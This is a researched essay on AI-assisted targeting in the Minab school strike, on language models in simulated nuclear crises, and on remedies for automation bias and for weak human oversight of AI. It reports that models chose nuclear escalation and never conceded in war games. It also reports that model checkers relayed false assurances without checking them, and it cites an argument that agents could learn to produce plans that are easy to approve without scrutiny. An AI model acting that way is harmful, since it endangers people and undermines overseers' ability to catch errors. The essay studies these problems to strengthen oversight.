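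Bloomberg reported in June that an analyst had detected the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database that planners use for targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays American press reports, adds that people reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, and that they used seven-year-old imagery. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

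In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise the targets. Planners relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and supports an operation from choosing targets to commanding the strike. Maven cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

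Maven also needs far fewer people. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit that used it before the war matched, with 20 staff, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of those 2,000 were probably doing work that a computer does better, but any of them might also have noticed a football pitch. Over three ten-hour days, 20 people can spend six hours of one person's time on each of 100 targets, or 36 minutes on each of 1,000.

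Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, and the team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had gone from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from these units reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine in recent years but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official cited by The Decoder thought it unthinkable to skip this check on the first day of a campaign.

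Accounts conflict on whether the commanders had a warning. In July, CNN's sources said the targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as out of date, and that senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. According to Straight Arrow News's summary, two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. But The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, says confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage of review. Both accounts could be true if the reviewers never saw the warnings or were so used to them that they ignored them. The published inquiry would need to settle this, because a commander who knowingly used an outdated record is much more to blame than one who had no reason to doubt it.

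Opinions about the role of AI have changed since the spring. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts for missing the changes in the images or failing to record a school that an internet search would have found. On this account, the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound was a fixed target that people had probably chosen long before.

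The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September agreed about the stale record but added that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected the AI to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for supplying sound data or spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. Such a check was evidently feasible, but Palantir may never have promised one.

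The March and September accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake, and others then seem to have taken Maven's lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong, which is an omission error. Adding more reviewers did little good because the analysts, lawyers and commanders all worked from the same wrong classification, so their errors were correlated, like those of several copies of one program.

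An outdated record can cause such a disaster without any AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA director, George Tenet, told Congress that his officers had used a faulty method to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer telephoned colleagues to raise doubts, but the bombing went ahead. Maven therefore can't be the whole explanation for Minab. It probably sped up the process and gave people unwarranted reassurance.

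None of the accounts suggests that anybody attacked the school out of fear, anger or revenge, so a robot without those feelings would have had no advantage. But a United Nations fact-finding mission said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

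The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the inquiry's report until after the elections. Officials had told Bloomberg that the inquiry was nearly complete months earlier. Both houses of Congress were working on bills to force the report's release.

### Language models in simulated crises

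At Minab, software helped to prepare targets for a war that people had decided to start. Researchers have also studied what language models would do if they advised on that kind of decision, or made it. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis to 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models that simulated such teams. In the scenario, American warships face a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The players advise the president twice, once before and once after an AI-controlled weapon misfires and causes casualties among the Chinese crews, and can recommend any of 21 actions over the two rounds.

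GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models were more inclined than the experts to tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. The models failed badly at imitating individuals. A simulated team of pacifists acted much like a team of "aggressive sociopaths", and the simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call "a farcical harmony".

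These models are now very old. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with human results in four crisis simulations, each played over several rounds. The best-known results of 2026, however, come from a study without human players, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led imaginary nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

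| Highest level reached, share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. No model surrendered or made any concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look much less dangerous.

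The 95 per cent figure counts a game if either side crossed the line. Counted by player, the share is 32 of 42, or 76 per cent. The levels are also cumulative, so a model that threatened a strategic strike counts as having passed the level of tactical use even if it never fired anything. Some of the games may therefore have contained only threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the same percentage as threats. Payne also built in random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and these occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Only Gemini chose all-out war, while both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents, although it had already chosen very aggressive moves.

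The instructions also encouraged aggression. They gave one leader a high tolerance for risk and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that warning when explaining why it had to press its advantage.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less support for nuclear weapons when they asked eight models for advice on single decisions. Across 76 escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM). Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended actual strikes most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. Two of the five options were nuclear, so random choice would have produced a nuclear recommendation 40 per cent of the time.

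The gap between the two studies resembles the range of results in Milgram's experiments, where the share who obeyed depended heavily on how he arranged the room. Details that should matter less also changed the models' recommendations. Seven of the eight models were most likely to recommend nuclear options when advising North Korea, which may reflect strategy or just the country's reputation. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

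Such experiments have produced alarming headlines, as Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, but these results can't fairly be compared with the record of real leaders, none of whom has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. A player in a war game, human or machine, suffers no real losses when a city is destroyed, and people who launch missiles in a seminar room might behave quite differently in office. The aim of Payne's games was also to win, whereas a president may be happy with a draw. A fair comparison needs people who play the same game under the same rules, and even that would only show how people behave in a game.

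Records of real crises avoid this problem because the governments involved had something to lose. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the moves of its simulated states with those of real governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. But, as Payne points out, the world has had only 80 years with nuclear weapons, and we can study only the crises that ended without their use, some of which may have ended that way by luck.

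Payne also suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may lack this restraint. Arkin, however, considers lack of fear a robot's great advantage. Fear probably makes a soldier at a checkpoint more dangerous and a president with nuclear weapons less so, because the soldier can make himself safer by shooting, while the president can't make himself safer by launching the weapons.

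War games can do harm even if they predict nothing. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise in which people played NATO and an AI played Russia. If the AI in such exercises never backs down, as in Payne's games, officers may learn to expect the same of real opponents.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI models are therefore more likely to be used for advice than to make the decision, and their advice is inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. A president who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give a different answer the next time.

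## What reduces overreliance on machine advice

A user who asks a language model the same question five times and gets different answers has some warning, but most wrong advice comes without any. Designers, employers and lawmakers have therefore tried other ways to stop people from accepting it. A trial of any such remedy has to measure both how much less often people accept wrong advice and how much more often they reject right advice, because simply telling people that the machine is useless would make them reject much of its right advice too.

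### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept advice. Doctors did this with checklists and diagnostic pauses before they had AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and, for each one, had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

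| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but workers without AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so forcing must also have led workers to miss some answers they would otherwise have got right. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, workers found the ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 67 per cent of the time with forcing. In 100 meals, forcing therefore added about five right answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. The trade is worthwhile if the machine's errors are unusually harmful,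 as when a program misses a rare but deadly disease.

Workers tended to do worst on the misleading meals when they liked and trusted the system most, so an office that let its staff choose the design might well end up with the less safe one. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing improved complete answers, which included the replacement, mainly among people who enjoy thinking hard. Those who enjoy it less improved about as much as the others at finding the ingredient.

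### A machine that gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the same remedy with a failing AI. Their 48 participants, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification before they listened. The other half gave their own answer first and could then change it. All of them had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, but the researchers lowered its accuracy after every ten recordings.

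| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Above the AI's, below their own unaided level |
| 21–30 | 50% | Above the AI's, below their own unaided level |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58.3% |

The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so participants could answer correctly only by rejecting its advice. The picture on the screen also no longer matched the sound. Even so, only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

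Answering before seeing the AI's verdict did not help. In the last ten recordings, participants who answered first were right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for those who saw the verdict first. The participants who answered first had not become worse at answering unaided over the experiment, so they were giving up right answers they had already written down.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants doubted themselves before they doubted the machine. Their confidence in their own first answers had fallen by the third set of recordings, but their trust in the AI didn't fall noticeably until the fourth. This explanation is tentative, but some arithmetic makes it plausible. If a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, she should expect the AI to be right in six out of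 seven disagreements, so she should defer to it. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50 per cent, she will be right in four out of five disagreements, but she can't tell from a disagreement alone that anything has changed.

A doctor would disagree with the AI more often when the AI malfunctions. For the same doctor, disagreements would rise from about 2 cases in 10 to 5 in 10 if the AI's accuracy fell to 50 per cent, and to 8 in 10 if the AI were always wrong. Few people keep such a tally in their heads, but a hospital's computer could keep one for all its doctors, as long as they record their answers before seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor with a patient in front of her.

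*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between weak and strong forms of the bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Answering first makes people look at the evidence, so it should help mostly with the weak form. The heart-sound participants, however, had already listened to the recording.

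The trial was small and the AI always declined in the same order, so tiredness may have played a part. Other results are mixed too. In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first. But in a study by Agudo and others of judgements about a defendant's guilt, people who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

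### Warnings and stated confidence

The heart-sound participants had one accuracy figure for the whole system, and it was out of date by the time they needed it. A warning about a particular case can work better. Qazi and colleagues tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with AI training judged six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also received a nudge, a prompt that influences a choice without restricting it. This group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light, both based on the average judgement of three other language models.

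Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, they scored about 15 points higher on those. The interval is wide, so the benefit could be very small. Because the doctors received both parts of the nudge together, the trial can't show which part worked.

A green light on a wrong recommendation could make doctors more likely to accept it. Suppose doctors normally accept 60 of every 100 wrong recommendations. With a light, they accept 20 per cent of those it marks red and 90 per cent of those it marks green. If it marks 80 of the 100 red, they will accept 34. If it marks only 30 red, they will accept 69, more than without the light. In this example, the light has to mark at least 43 of the 100 red to reduce the number that doctors accept.

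Showing users a machine's confidence can also help, but only if that confidence is lower when the machine is wrong. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some workers saw how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain, but they did no better than workers who saw only its explanation. However, Ethical Psychology (2026), a website that summarises a 2012 review of 74 studies by Goddard and colleagues, lists regularly updated confidence levels among the factors that reduce automation bias. It also lists the position of advice on the screen and providing information instead of a recommendation. Many of the aids in that review were simpler than today's, and a language model that sounds equally sure of every answer gives users little of this help.

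### Explanations that are easier to check than the task

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users but seldom make their decisions more accurate. Developers have often hoped that users would spot a machine's mistakes if it gave reasons, but some explanations were so simple that they misled people. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, explanations with little information were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Other explanations failed because they were too hard to follow, as in a study of personnel selection with 1,403 people. Radiologists who saw heat maps of suspicious areas tended to look at those areas and neglect the rest.

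*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on the difficulty of the maze, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. In a large maze, for example, tracing a route that the AI has drawn takes seconds, while finding one may take minutes.

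In the simplest version of this idea, a check is worth making if

*e* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *L* is the loss that the check would prevent and *c* is the cost of checking. If the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and an error takes 300 minutes to put right, a perfect check is worth 6 minutes. A reviewer who needs 10 minutes for the check will sensibly skip it, but if an explanation shortens it to 1 minute, she should make it. If the machine improves until it is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the check is worth just 18 seconds, and even the good explanation won't persuade her.

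When someone could lose their home or their life because of an error, the loss *L* is so large that almost any check is worth making. But the reviewer bears the effort of checking, *c*, while the loss usually falls on someone else, so she may skip checks that would be worth making for the patient or the claimant. A good explanation therefore works best if her employer also gives her the time to use it.

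Romeo and Conti see a tension between Vasconcelos, who found that easy explanations reduce overreliance, and Buçinca and colleagues, who found that making people work harder does. The two findings are compatible if people put the effort into judging the case rather than deciphering the explanation. Even easy checking can mislead people, because a real source could still seem to support a wrong answer, as with the easily checked citations from CORA, the dermatology assistant.

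### Training, accountability and workload

Training can teach people how machines fail or how to do the task itself. *Check the box!*, a 2023 paper on personnel selection by Kupfer and colleagues, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which some participants learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system's output. They did better than participants without this instruction. Working in a crew instead of alone made no difference. In the paper's own experiment, people who knew that the AI could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly.

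A general course in AI is not enough by itself, since wrong advice still lowered the scores of the trained doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Knowledge of the task may matter more. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 210 nurses and doctors in which those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong advice about wounds. That training was not assigned at random, so the people who sought it may already have been more careful. The West Point cadets also resisted wrong advice, but it is unclear for the same reason how much their education contributed.

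Goddard and colleagues also list accountability as a remedy, and its effect probably depends on what people have to answer for. Being responsible for the result gives a pilot a reason to check the gauge, but a judge who only has to justify departing from a risk score has a reason to follow it even when she doubts it. Romeo and Conti say that accountability lacks empirical support, because stressing people's responsibility had no significant effect on how carefully they checked in an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. That is too sweeping, because *Check the box!*, the paper reporting that experiment, cites a flight-simulator study in which people relied less on the automation when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

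Reducing workload has better support. Romeo and Conti report that the harder it is to verify advice, the more people trust it without good reason, and that shorter decision times made people follow AI suggestions more closely. This fits the older engine-monitoring experiment, in which participants caught nearly all the failures when watching for them was their only job. Reducing workload is expensive, however, because organisations often buy advisory software to handle more cases with fewer people, and an office that halves its reviewers' caseload may lose most of the savings it expected.

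### Using a second machine to check the first

A machine can check another machine's advice without getting tired, but it may share the other's errors. Kim and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues found that when one language model makes a mistake, others often make the same one. The traffic light in the nudge trial used three models as checkers, but it was tested on errors that people had planted, which the models had no particular reason to share. If a language model had made the error itself, all three checkers might have agreed with it and turned the light green.

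Machines can also rely too much on other machines. *Trusting the Tool* tested eleven set-ups of language models from four companies on pairs of program functions, one with a security flaw and one with that flaw repaired. The models also read notes from an automated code-analysis tool. Some notes wrongly marked a missing safety check as present, and others wrongly marked a check as missing when the repair had added it.

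| Note from the tool | Effect on the models |
|---|---|
| False reassurance that a check exists | Found fewer real flaws, by up to 19 percentage points |
| False alarm that a check is missing | No significant loss of accuracy |

Models that read a false alarm often looked for the missing check and found it, but they usually didn't look after reading a false reassurance. Some of Maven's users apparently made the same mistake before the Minab strike. A second machine that receives the first one's assurances may therefore pass them on without checking them, and the person who receives them will believe that two systems have checked the case.

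Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The best such instruction seemed to work in the first tests but failed on new code. In another approach, a model checked every note against the code in a separate step and was then shown which notes had proved false. This raised its accuracy by 12 points when it was given false reassurances. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance. In these tests, the checker had all the evidence it needed in the code. But if a benefits decision is based on an outdated record, a model that checks it against the same record cannot find the error. It needs separate evidence, such as the claimant's payslips.

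### Overseers who lose their skills

Most of these trials lasted no more than a few hours and tested one piece of advice at a time. AI agents are harder to oversee because they carry out long tasks in many steps and can change files or move money along the way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, points out that most research on oversight consists of artificial checking exercises or general theory, so it offers little evidence about overseeing agents.

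Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an AI agent weakens the skills that oversight requires. The agent asks users to approve steps faster than they can properly examine them, so they start approving by habit. They also practise the underlying work less, which makes them worse at recognising a bad step. Bainbridge made much the same argument about industrial plants in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat users' approvals as evidence of good work and train the next version of the agent on them, it may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim.

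The first part of this argument is better supported than the second. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who assumed code was correct because it passed its tests, and who felt distant from code they had to review. They also cite a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about whether someone can still recognise a dangerous step. The training loop is only a possibility. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts. This shows that the new task is harder, but not that people can't learn it.

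Their remedies include regular work without the AI, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. They also recommend planting known errors in the AI's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Planted errors may make overseers more alert, which can distort an experiment but helps an employer. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the employer adds one planted error per 100, the overseer meets 11 errors in 1,000 cases instead of one.

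Planted errors also let the office measure how often overseers accept faulty advice. If they accept 30 out of 50 planted errors, their acceptance rate for such errors is roughly 60 per cent, give or take 14 points. Real errors may be harder to spot, and the office must make sure that no planted error takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the figures to judge staff. Overseers who expect to be judged on speed of review, for instance, may leave files open for longer.

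### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, requires that overseers be aware of automation bias and able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and intervene. The flight-simulator experiment suggests that awareness can help, but the heart-sound trial suggests that it won't be enough if overseers cannot tell when the machine has started to fail.

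These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Regulators could use the delay to find out which forms of oversight work, since the evidence so far gives organisations little guidance on how to meet the requirement.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required of them, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a doubtful program, assign an official to oversee it and claim that the public is safe. If the program does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. Before an agency adopts a program, Green would require it to show that the program is suitable and that the proposed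 oversight works, and would give the public a say.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that an imperfect check may be better than none. A reviewer who catches a third of wrong refusals and overturns almost no right decisions does some good, even if less than the law promised. The rule also gives claimants a person to complain to. And if an agency has to prove its software safe, it may keep relying on officials who have never faced a similar requirement and whose errors may be worse.

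This reply works only if somebody measures how well the human check works. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards: the person and the machine together should do better than the machine alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the first standard while the AI was reliable and the second once it became unreliable. They would still have satisfied a law that required only a doctor's presence. Green's demand for evidence therefore seems right, but it should apply equally to whatever the software would replace.

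### Remedies that also restrain people

Most remedies for overreliance assume that the person wants the right answer. If an official wants to refuse a claimant, a 30-second wait imposed by the screen will not change his mind, and a good explanation from the machine may give him a better excuse. Restraining him requires remedies that don't depend on his good will.

| Remedy | Against wrong machine advice | Against wrongdoing by the user or employer |
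|---|---|---|
| Warning lights and easily checked explanations | Can help | Little or no use |
| Recording one's own answer first | Mixed results | Leaves evidence, if an outsider can read it |
| Planted errors | Reveal who has stopped checking | Reveal neglect, but not careful dishonesty |
| Keeping reviewers from profiting if they approve | Some help | Removes one motive |
| Audit records and independent review | Find faults after the event | Effective if the organisation can't withhold the files |
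| Appeal to an outside body | Corrects single cases | Corrects single cases, whatever the motive |

Recording an official's first answer, before he sees the machine's advice, can help auditors detect whether he applies that advice selectively. Suppose his first answers treat two groups of claimants alike, but he then accepts the machine's fraud warnings mainly for one of them. His final decisions alone might look like ordinary agreement with the software. Comparing them with his first answers would reveal the pattern, though a cautious official could falsify his first answers too.

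Independent review matters more than the amount of evidence. Horizon's fault logs did not help the postmasters until outside experts could read them. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that nobody inside an organisation should review an output they benefit from. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on recovering welfare debts should not decide which debts are real.

Appeals protect people from both machine errors and officials' spite, because the tribunal considers only whether the decision was right. But they don't help people who don't appeal. If software wrongly refuses 200 people, half of them appeal, and the tribunal corrects nine out of ten of the appealed decisions, 110 people still go without their money. People least able to collect documents and meet deadlines will probably be overrepresented among them.

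Appeals can also leave the cause of the errors in place. Robodebt, for example, continued for years after tribunal members began to rule against it. Someone who keeps correcting the same error needs the power to stop the program, or at least to make the agency look for everyone else the error has affected.
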